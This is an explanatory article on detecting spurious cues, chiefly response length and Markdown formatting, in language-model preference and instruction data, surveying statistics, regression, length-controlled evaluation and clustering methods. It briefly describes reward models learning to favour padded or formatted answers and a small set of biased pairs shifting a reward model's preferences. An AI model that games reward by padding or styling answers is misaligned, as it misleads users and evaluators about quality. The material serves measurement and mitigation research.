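# Detecting spurious cues such as response length or formatting in language model fine-tuning data

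## What a spurious cue is and why fine-tuning picks it up

Fine-tuning is the stage of training in which developers take a language model that can already continue a text and teach it to answer people. They train it on example answers to imitate and on pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in such a dataset but is not what the label should measure. Length is the best-known example. If annotators usually picked the longer of two answers, a model can score well in training by favouring length, and its developers may not notice until it starts padding its answers. Bullet points, bold type, flattery and stock phrases can also be spurious cues.

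### The data and what training does with it

*Instruction data* consist of prompts with example answers. The model learns to reproduce each answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the data include no rejected alternatives. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. According to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instruction training makes certain features of text more regular in the output, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

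Preference pairs reach the model by two routes. In the older one, developers first train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score that stands in for human judgment, and then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. The usual basis for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

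If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The newer method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs. The reward is based on the ratio between the probability the model now assigns to a response and the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference model).

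Neither route has access to the annotator's reasons. Lambert shows two answers to someone who wants to sleep better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, a numbered list and bullets, and it also advises getting morning light, getting up if you lie awake, and seeing a clinician if the trouble lasts. If an annotator prefers the second answer, training can reinforce any of its extra advice, its length and its numbered list.

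### What makes a cue spurious

A feature $X$ is a spurious cue for a label $Y$ if knowing $X$ changes the probability of $Y$, so that $P(Y\mid X)\neq P(Y)$, and $X$ is not part of the intended objective. In preference data, $Y$ might be "response A is the chosen one" and $X$ "response A is the longer one". Instruction data have no chosen and rejected responses, so the label is the example answer or some property of it, and the cue is often in the prompt. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) documents that language models, including ones that have been through many rounds of training and alignment, associate recurring sentence patterns with particular subject domains.

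The first condition is a matter of counting. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test of proportions. If the feature occurs $n$ times, goes with the label in a share $\hat p$ of them, and would go with it in a share $p_0$ by chance, then

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

If the longer response wins 52% of the time in a dataset of 100 pairs, $z$ is 0.4, which is consistent with chance. With 10,000 pairs, the same win rate gives a $z$ of 4, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gardner and colleagues show that collecting more data of the same kind does not remove such a bias. In their model of biased collection, annotators discard an example with probability $r$ whenever the feature appears with the label they don't associate with it. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share that have the associated label settles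 at $1/(2-r)$. With $r=0.2$, that is about 56% instead of 50%, however large the dataset.

This research began with datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction tended to negate the given sentence, so words like "nobody" alone came to predict the label "contradiction". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this correlation is absent from text that people write under more natural conditions.

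The second condition is harder to check, and counting can't settle it. Gardner and colleagues would avoid the check altogether. They argue that in a language-understanding task *every* correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, because context can always reverse what a word contributes. Even "amazing" should not count by itself as evidence of a positive review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, thinks this goes too far. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, so a count treats them alike. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it.

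In Eisenstein's toy grammar, a word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If negated and plain phrases are equally common in positive and negative reviews, no single word correlates with the label, but inserting "isn't" still flips it. A feature must correlate with the label to be spurious in the causal sense, but correlation alone does not make it spurious. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness requires knowledge of the task, which seems right.

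For preference data, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. But nobody observes the true reward, and many reward functions explain the same set of comparisons equally well. A spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

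*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that models favour long responses because length correlates with comprehensiveness in the training data. People do want comprehensive responses, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference is independent of length, because people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for detail.

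*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, and a good model should ignore them. Others are necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label. For example, the word "not" does not settle whether two sentences contradict each other, but a reader who ignores it will get many cases wrong. The paper defines necessity as the probability that removing the feature would change the label, and sufficiency as the probability that adding it would produce the label. Irrelevant features score low on both. Length is probably irrelevant for some prompts and necessary for others. An extra paragraph that repeats the answer is irrelevant, but a proof with half its steps missing is too short.

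Removing all effect of length on a model's behavior is usually the wrong goal. *One Bias After Another (2026)* sets a narrower one. Length alone should not change the reward when correctness is held fixed, and it should not lift a wrong answer above a right one. The paper tests this on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can be minimal or run to several hundred words and still be correct. Most chatbot requests don't allow that much variation, so someone has to decide how much detail the user wanted.

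### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

A cue can correlate with the labels in a dataset without the trained model using it, for example because other features already account for the labels. A model may also depend on a cue that does not predict the labels in this dataset, because it learned to use that cue in earlier training. Below, *reliance* means how much a trained model's output depends on the cue.

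Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, an inference dataset, for association with a label. They found far more associated words than earlier work had reported, including common ones such as "for" and "to". To test whether models had learned these associations, they gave trained models inputs containing a single word. On SNLI, the model's probability for the matching label was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for strongly associated words than for weakly associated ones. On RTE, another inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points with a different model.

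A model's measured reliance on a cue, though, also depends on the data used to measure it. Lamparth and colleagues define a linear version of reliance by regressing the reward on a list of features and taking the coefficient on length as the model's reliance on length. They stress that this coefficient depends on the listed features and the sampled responses as well as the reward model, so changing the responses changes it. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem with a model thought to over-rely on word overlap between two sentences. On high-overlap pairs without entailment, it got 56.2% right in one test set and 93.6% in another. The harder set also contained grammar that the model had rarely seen, so part of its apparent reliance on overlap may have been difficulty with the passive voice.

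### Two ways a cue gains weight

A model can pick up a spurious cue even when it is trained on honest comparisons. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) gives the most explicit account of how this happens. It studies log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the response's features. Some features determine how good the response is, and the rest are spurious.

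The argument fits into two features. For each pair, let $c$ be the chosen response's lead in quality and $s$ its lead in the cue, say length. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the weights that training adds to the reference model. The DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(w_c c+w_s s)\big),$$

where $\beta$ governs how closely the model stays to its reference. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. (Training a reward model is the special case with $\beta=1$ and a reference of zero, so the results carry over.)

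As long as $\beta(w_c c+w_s s)$ stays small, a straight line approximates $\sigma$ well, and the average gradient vanishes where two linear equations hold. Scale both features so that $c^2$ and $s^2$ average 1, and write $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ for the average leads and $\rho$ for the average of the product $cs$. Then

$$w_c+\rho w_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\mu_c,\qquad \rho w_c+w_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\mu_s,$$

and solving for the weight on the cue gives

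$$w_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator *mean spurious bias*. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight even when it is unrelated to quality ($\rho=0$).

The second term is *correlation leakage*. Suppose chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average, so that $\mu_s=0$, but length and quality are positively correlated within pairs. With $\mu_c=0.4$ and $\rho=0.5$, the weight on length is minus one half of the weight on quality. Because better responses tend to be longer in this dataset, we would expect chosen responses to be longer too. They are not, and the regression compensates with a negative weight on length. Comparing average lengths would not reveal this problem.

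Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\rho$ differs from zero, the weight on the cue is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is nonzero unless the two terms cancel ($\mu_s=\rho\mu_c$). They cancel when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and respond to quality alone, and the model can measure quality without error. Given enough data, logistic regression then recovers the true weights, including a weight of zero on the cue. The theorem therefore applies when one of these conditions fails, for example because annotators give some credit for length itself, or because the model has only a noisy measure of quality and length adds information.

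Even with perfect annotators, the cancellation holds only at the end of training. At the first step, the update to $w_s$ is proportional to $\mu_s$ alone, so a cue that is only correlated with quality gains weight immediately. In a simulation whose annotators judged only quality, the weight on the spurious features overshot the predicted value, drifted back down, and was still too high after 15,000 steps.

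### Correct labels and more data

The practical upshot is that correct labels and unlimited data do not by themselves keep a cue out. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which comes from the weight on the cue and does not shrink. To a first approximation, the second changes the training objective by

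$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,w_s\,(\mu_s^{\text{new}}-\mu_s^{\text{train}}).$$

When the cue behaves in deployment as it did in training, the bracketed term is zero and relying on the cue does no harm. A good score on held-out data from the same source therefore does not rule out harmful reliance, and features whose relation to the label changes between settings are especially suspect.

Two experiments support this beyond the linear case. In the first, a small neural network learned from synthetic pairs in which a shortcut predicted quality better than the genuine features did because it was less noisy (a noise scale of 0.15 against 1.0). When the researchers reversed the shortcut, accuracy fell to about 25%, and it stayed near that level even when they increased the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000.

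The second used a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 5,000 synthetic comparisons between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, and every label was correct. Details such as the street number, lobby size and age of the building were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data but had no effect on it. After DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on data similar to the training set, 74% when the irrelevant details were no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of responses that are about equal in quality but differ in the spurious features, with the chosen response picked at random. When ties made up 30% of the training set, accuracy in the reversed case rose to 87%, and accuracy on similar data did not fall.

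Deep networks also tend to rely on spurious cues for a reason the linear analysis leaves out. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that training on average loss favours whichever predictive feature is easier to learn. Response length, for example, is much easier to learn than whether an argument is sound.

### What the analysis assumes

The closed-form weights hold for log-linear policies whose scaled margins stay well below 1. The formula was less accurate in simulations with larger margins, and in one of them it matched the trained weights only after a correction for the curvature of $\sigma$. The language-model evidence comes from one small model and an invented hotel catalogue with a correlation of 0.99. Moya and colleagues suggest trying natural preference data next.

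The theory assumes that features divide cleanly into those that determine quality and those that don't, which is the assumption that matters most for detection. It also assumes that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. That is safe to assume for street numbers, but it fails for length whenever a user wants the added detail.

The choice of problem is also open to objection, because the theorems are most striking when the labels are right, and labels in real datasets often record what looked good to a hurried annotator. Appearance is then the best available predictor of the label, so a model that relies almost entirely on it is fitting the data correctly, and leakage isn't needed to explain that reliance. Tie training may not help, because it requires pairs of equal quality, which the hurried annotator could not recognise.

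A partial remedy is to add a slower, more careful judge. Training on pairs that this judge rates as equal, but that differ in superficial appeal, can reduce the weight on cues that fooled only the hurried judge. It does not remove cues that fool both judges, and any detection method that treats the careful judge's labels as the truth would also miss them.

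## Measuring a suspected cue such as length or formatting

Checking whether a suspected cue predicts the labels takes only a few lines of code, though interpreting the result is harder. The code computes the feature for both responses in each preference pair, takes the difference, and compares it with the annotator's choice. For length, the feature is a word or token count. For formatting, it is the number of bold phrases, headers or list items, which a text search can find because chatbots mark them with symbols such as asterisks (a notation called Markdown).

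### Basic statistics

If the longer response wins 620 of 1,000 pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response is right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test of proportions from the previous section gives a $z$ of 7.6, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The same result can be expressed as an odds ratio. If the two responses are in random order and A is the first, the odds that the annotator chose A are 620 to 380 (1.63) when A is longer and 380 to 620 (0.61) when A is shorter. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.66. Some analyses report the 1.63 instead, so two papers can give different figures for identical data.

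For rare features such as emojis, the informative pairs are those in which only one response has the feature. If 10 of 1,000 pairs differ in this way and the response with the emoji is chosen in 9 of them, its win rate is 90%. But emojis appear in 0.9% of chosen responses and 0.1% of rejected ones, a gap that is easy to overlook in a summary table.

To check whether a trained reward model relies on length, researchers sample several responses to each prompt, correlate length with reward within each prompt, and average the results. Pooling all the prompts would mix in differences between prompts, since a request for an essay gets longer answers than a request for a date and may also get higher or lower scores. A high within-prompt correlation suggests that the model relies on length but doesn't prove it, because the longer responses may also have better content.

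### The same 62% from different raters

Suppose someone has also checked which response is more correct in each of the 1,000 pairs in the invented dataset. The table shows two ways the longer response could win 620 times.

| Compared with the shorter response, the longer one is | Pairs | Longer wins, dataset A | Longer wins, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| more correct | 500 | 450 (90%) | 335 (67%) |
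| equally correct | 300 | 150 (50%) | 180 (60%) |
| less correct | 200 | 20 (10%) | 105 (52.5%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 620 (62%) |

In dataset A, the more correct response wins 90% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, and the longer response wins half of the equally correct pairs. Length therefore has no effect once correctness is fixed, and longer responses win more often overall only because they are more often correct. In dataset B, the raters favour length, since the longer response wins 60% of the equally correct pairs and slightly more than half of the pairs in which it is less correct.

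Logistic regression does the same comparison in one step. Let $c$ be 1 if the longer response is more correct, 0 if the two are equal and −1 if it is less correct, and fit

$$P(\text{longer wins})=\sigma(a+bc).$$

The constant $a$ measures the advantage of the longer response when both responses are equally correct. The fitted values are $a=0$ and $b\approx2.20$ for dataset A, and $a\approx0.41$ and $b\approx0.30$ for dataset B. In dataset B, the odds are therefore 3 to 2 in favour of the longer response when correctness is equal. If the model includes more features, each has its own term, and each coefficient estimates that feature's effect with the others held fixed.

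The raters of Dataset A did not favor length itself, but a reward model that judges correctness imperfectly may still learn from this dataset to rely on length, for the reason Moya and colleagues give.

Holding correctness fixed also reduces the sample size. In dataset B, the 180 wins in 300 pairs with equal correctness give a $z$ of 3.5. If a researcher could check only 100 pairs, about 30 would have equal correctness, and 18 wins out of 30 would give a $z$ of 1.1, which is consistent with chance.

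Real preference data seldom include correctness ratings, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed medical comparisons in which clinicians chose between two chatbot answers and rated both for accuracy and harmlessness. The winning answers tended to be longer. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers fitted separate regressions on different groups of features and measured the fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for features that predict nothing and 1 for perfect prediction. The regression on accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, and the one on length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. Using all the features together raised the score to only 0.731, so the two groups carry much of the same information.

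That makes it hard to say how much of the clinicians' preference was superficial. Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features, but completeness matters in a medical answer. The same clinician also chose between the answers and rated them, so a good overall impression of an answer could have raised all its ratings. An effect of length would be easiest to isolate in the 37% of comparisons where the clinician rated both answers equally accurate.

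### Singhal and colleagues on length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, made the first thorough study of length in preference training. They used three datasets with different kinds of label. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of long answers to open questions. From Stack they took 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes. They also used 40,000 pairs from RLCD, a synthetic dataset in which a language model wrote both responses and was instructed to make the rejected one unhelpful.

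They then balanced each dataset by length. They grouped pairs by the size of the length difference, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded surplus pairs from each group so that the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter. The table gives the accuracy of always choosing the longer response in the original data, followed by the reward model's accuracy and its within-prompt correlation with length before and after balancing.

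| Dataset | Longer-response rule | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

WebGPT's labels have the weakest length preference of the three datasets, at 55.7%, but its reward model has the strongest correlation with length. Ranking the datasets by label preference would therefore have put the worst case last. One likely reason is that WebGPT's labels are hard to predict from anything else, so a weak cue makes up a large share of what a model can learn from them.

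After balancing, the WebGPT reward model was barely better than guessing. Either it had learned little apart from length, or the reduced dataset was too small for it to learn more. On Stack, the correlation disappeared and accuracy stayed well above chance, so that model had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Balancing makes length useless as a predictor on its own, but it doesn't remove other differences between the two kinds of response, and some of those may correlate with length in newly sampled text.

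Singhal and colleagues also held length fixed to measure how much reinforcement learning against the reward model raised the average reward. They grouped outputs into 20-token bands by length and measured the improvement within each band. On WebGPT, this within-band improvement made up only 2% of the total gain, and the other 98% came from writing longer answers. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

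### Lists, bold text, links and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared preferred and rejected responses for length and six other patterns: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening tone. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

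The differences were smaller (198 words against 175) in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average of those scores determined the label.

A longer response has more room for a list or an exclamation mark, so length may explain some of these differences. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses with each pattern, removed only the pattern, and had preference models compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with links 87%, with emojis 87%, and with lists 76%.

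Feature counts in a dataset's preferred and rejected responses were a fair guide to the preferences of the model trained on it, with exceptions. One reward model gave higher scores to responses with bold text, lists and links but lower scores to those with exclamation marks, which were slightly rarer among the preferred responses in its training data. Zephyr, a model trained by DPO on UltraFeedback, preferred responses with exclamation marks 72% of the time. The paper calls this consistent with the data, but by its counts exclamation marks are less common in preferred responses (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%).

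The paper's best-known result is that a small amount of biased data made a reward model more likely to choose formatted responses. The training data was a version of UltraFeedback without any examples containing bold text or lists, plus added pairs in which the formatted version always won. Without any added pairs, the reward model chose lists 51% of the time. It chose them 71.5% of the time when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

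Counting wins among only the pairs that differ in formatting would have caught the problem in this experiment, because the formatted response won all of them. In ordinary data, a few hundred such pairs could be mixed with 20,000 others that also differ in their use of lists. If the response with lists won half of those others, 500 biased pairs would raise its overall win rate only to 51.2%. It is unclear whether the biased pairs would still bias the model, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the ordinary pairs that might have counteracted them.

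The 57.5% for bold text is only about two standard errors above 50%, but it comes from a model whose preference data contained no bold text. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-it, already used bold text and lists heavily, so the preference may have come from its earlier training. Measuring the preference data would not reveal a cue that entered that way.

### Later measurements of length

Later work has confirmed the preference for longer responses in most datasets and shown that average accuracy can hide large differences between pairs. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a test set from Anthropic's human preference data in which the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs. A standard reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B got 70% of all pairs right, but its accuracy was 81% when the chosen response was longer and 57% when it was shorter. A second model, built on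 Gemma2-9B, got 48% of the latter group right, which is worse than guessing. Splitting the accuracy this way takes no extra work and requires no correctness labels.

The same paper found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A linear correlation would therefore understate the effect on short answers and overstate it on long ones.

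Some newer datasets show a weaker preference for longer responses. *PIKA* (2025) describes a synthetic dataset in which a reward model chose among five candidate responses. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, about one and a half times the 20% expected by chance, though the paper takes this figure as a sign that length is not the dominant factor. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found a consistent but modest difference in length, and no single feature that could separate chosen from rejected responses.

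WebGPT showed that a modest difference in the labels does not rule out a bias in the trained model. *One Bias After Another* still found length bias in reward models in 2026. Lamparth and colleagues report that suppressing one cue can make a model rely more on others.

### Regression without correctness labels

If nobody has labelled correctness, a regression can still control for other things. The best-known example comes from evaluation, where the aim is to rank models fairly, but the method works equally well on training data. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions and reports how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They modelled the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction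 $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big).$$

The first two terms represent the general strength of the models. $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $s$ is its standard deviation. The tanh function makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

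The uncorrected benchmark was easy to manipulate. One version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, it scored 41.9% and 51.6% with the same instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant ($p=0.07$).

Dubois and colleagues put a small penalty on $\phi$ to guard against manipulation. Without it, a developer could cut answers short on exactly the questions that a model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would cancel them. The penalty makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. The same confusion can arise without manipulation, whenever short answers are bad for some other reason.

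In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length, headers, bold text and lists to a Bradley–Terry regression on users' votes. They divided the difference between two answers on each feature by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient, and formatting had secondary effects. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. They warn that an unmeasured factor could still raise both length and quality, as when a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and more likely to be right.

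### Words and phrases

Length is a single feature, but a dataset has tens of thousands of words and short phrases, and any of them could be a cue. Local mutual information ranks them. For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$, it multiplies the number of times they occur together by how much the phrase raises the probability of the label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=\mathrm{count}(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

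The count keeps out phrases that occurred twice and happened to have the same label both times, but it also lets in very common phrases that predict almost nothing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) applied the measure to SNLI, the inference dataset from the previous section, in which a third of the examples are labeled "contradiction". The top two-word phrase for that label was "in the", although only 42% of the examples containing it were contradictions. "Nobody is" ranked sixth, although every example containing it was a contradiction.

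Román Jaimes therefore replaced the count with its logarithm. "Nobody is" then came first with a score of 8.3, while "in the" would score about 2.2. Each of the top 15 phrases predicted contradiction about 85% of the time or more. They included "no one" and "is no", but also "is sleeping", "watching tv" and "a cat". The ranking doesn't explain why cats should signal a contradiction, so a person has to work out that annotators often contradicted a picture caption by inventing a different scene.

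For preference pairs, the labels are "chosen" and "rejected", and each applies to half of the responses. Suppose "I hope this helps" appears in 400 chosen and 100 rejected responses. Then $P(\text{chosen}\mid w)=0.8$, and the natural logarithm of $0.8/0.5$ is 0.47. The standard score is $400 \times 0.47 = 188$, and the log-frequency version is $\ln(400) \times 0.47 \approx 2.8$. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so scores from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

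### When longer is better

All these measures treat length as a possible spurious cue, but people may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) give the most direct evidence for this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the quality of a response into its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information it contains. They varied each and had GPT-4 compare the results with ordinary answers.

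Length alone evidently did not raise an answer's win rate with the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than ordinary ones. However, answers that the researchers asked to be comprehensive beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

This shows that one model can recognise crude padding, but not that readers wanted the extra information. Hu and colleagues measure information by conditional entropy, roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt, so an unpredictable digression scores as well as a useful fact. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the wordier answer and people chose the concise one.

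A second argument that length can be a legitimate cue comes from attempts to remove its influence. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that balancing the data by length more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. That would be a real loss if those prompts called for detail. But the prompts were grouped by the annotators' preference, and the dispute is over whether to trust that preference.

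Other evidence suggests that raters overvalue length. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. In the clinical data of Elhassan and colleagues, 50% of long responses had accuracy failures, compared with 24% of short ones, although the longer responses may have come from harder cases.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal drafts that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better draft was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so no regression could have separated the effect of length from that of quality. The researchers therefore had the model rewrite the weaker drafts to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked the same attorneys to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent draft's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

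If the reversal changed nothing but the sign of a length effect $L$, and $Q$ is the remaining effect of quality, then

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437,$$

which gives $L=13.3$ and $Q=7.0$ percentage points. About two thirds of the excellent draft's original advantage went with length. Yang and colleagues are careful not to call all of this bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

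In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap had no clear effect. The better draft won 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. The attorneys may have noticed which draft was longer without caring by how much. A regression on the number of extra words would then have shown almost no effect, so testing the sign of the difference as well as its size is useful.

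These results are consistent with a preference for answers that seem to contain more. Raters penalise obvious repetition, but they often reward extra material without checking whether it is right or needed. A length statistic can't show how much of that reward is justified. *compar:IA* (2026) similarly notes that, in votes collected by the French government's chatbot comparison site, a preference for longer or more confident answers is hard to separate from what users really want, and that some users may not read both responses carefully.

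### Limits of testing named cues

The obvious remedy is to label responses for correctness, but that is expensive outside fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Labels from another language model cost less, but the regression will then understate the effect of any cue that influences both that model and the raters.

Long answers tend to have more lists, and answers with lists tend to have more bold text. If two features almost always occur together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects, and small changes in the data can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. *JudgmentBench* had an extreme case of this problem and solved it by creating new responses.

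Testing many cues also produces false positives. If 5,000 phrases are all unrelated to the label, about 250 will still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, so a longer list needs a stricter threshold. In a large dataset, even tiny effects are significant, such as a win rate of 50.5% in 100,000 pairs. A cue that weak may not matter, but the WebGPT result is a reason to test the trained model before dismissing it.

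The most serious limit is that somebody has to think of the cue first. The first style controls on Chatbot Arena covered length and three kinds of formatting. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models had become more expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time. A user may prefer an answer because it appeared sooner, but loading time can't be measured directly from a dataset that stores only the text.

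Hiding part of the input can show that a dataset contains cues no one has identified. Román Jaimes trained a classifier on SNLI with the first sentence of each pair removed, which makes the task impossible to do properly. It still got 61.6% right, against 33.3% for guessing. The equivalent for preference data would be to hide the prompt and measure how often a model still picks the chosen response. A high score would show that the responses alone contain a good deal of information about the label, but it wouldn't identify the features responsible. Some of those features may be legitimate, since some answers are better than others whatever the prompt.

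## Finding subgroups by clustering

Clustering can find cues that researchers have not thought to test for. An algorithm groups similar examples, and a researcher checks whether a trained model does unusually badly on any group or whether one label is unusually common there. The researcher then reads the examples in those groups to identify the cue.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that this work, called slice finding or slice discovery, has covered few language tasks beyond simple ones such as sentiment analysis. Many of the results date from 2020 to 2024 and are now outdated, but they are still the best measurements of how often the method works, because image benchmarks come with labels for the hidden groups.

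### The procedure

1. Convert each example into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes so that similar examples get similar numbers.
2. Reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions, since distances become less informative when there are hundreds. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and a method called UMAP tries to keep neighbours together.
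3. Cluster the resulting points.
4. For each cluster, compute the model's error rate and the share of each label, preferably on examples the model did not train on.
5. Read a sample from the worst clusters next to a sample from the rest of the data.
6. Name the property that the examples share, and measure it directly.

The usual clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. A Gaussian mixture model allows clusters of different shapes and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster. To choose $k$, researchers often use the silhouette score. If a point's average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 for a well-separated point and close to 0 for one on a boundary.

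The fourth step can mislead, because someone who looks at many clusters will find a bad one by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of examples wrong and a researcher randomly divides 5,000 examples into 100 clusters of 50. The worst cluster will typically have an error rate of about 22%. To rule this out, the researcher can assign each of a fresh set of examples to its nearest cluster and check that the high error rate persists.

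### Why the errors gather in a subgroup

In Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show the bird against the matching background. Of the 4,795 images, 184 show a landbird on water and 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that used only the background would misclassify these 240 images and classify the other 4,555 correctly. Similarly, a reward model that relies on length is wrong more often on preference pairs where the annotator chose the shorter response, as with the 81% and 57% accuracies in the previous section.

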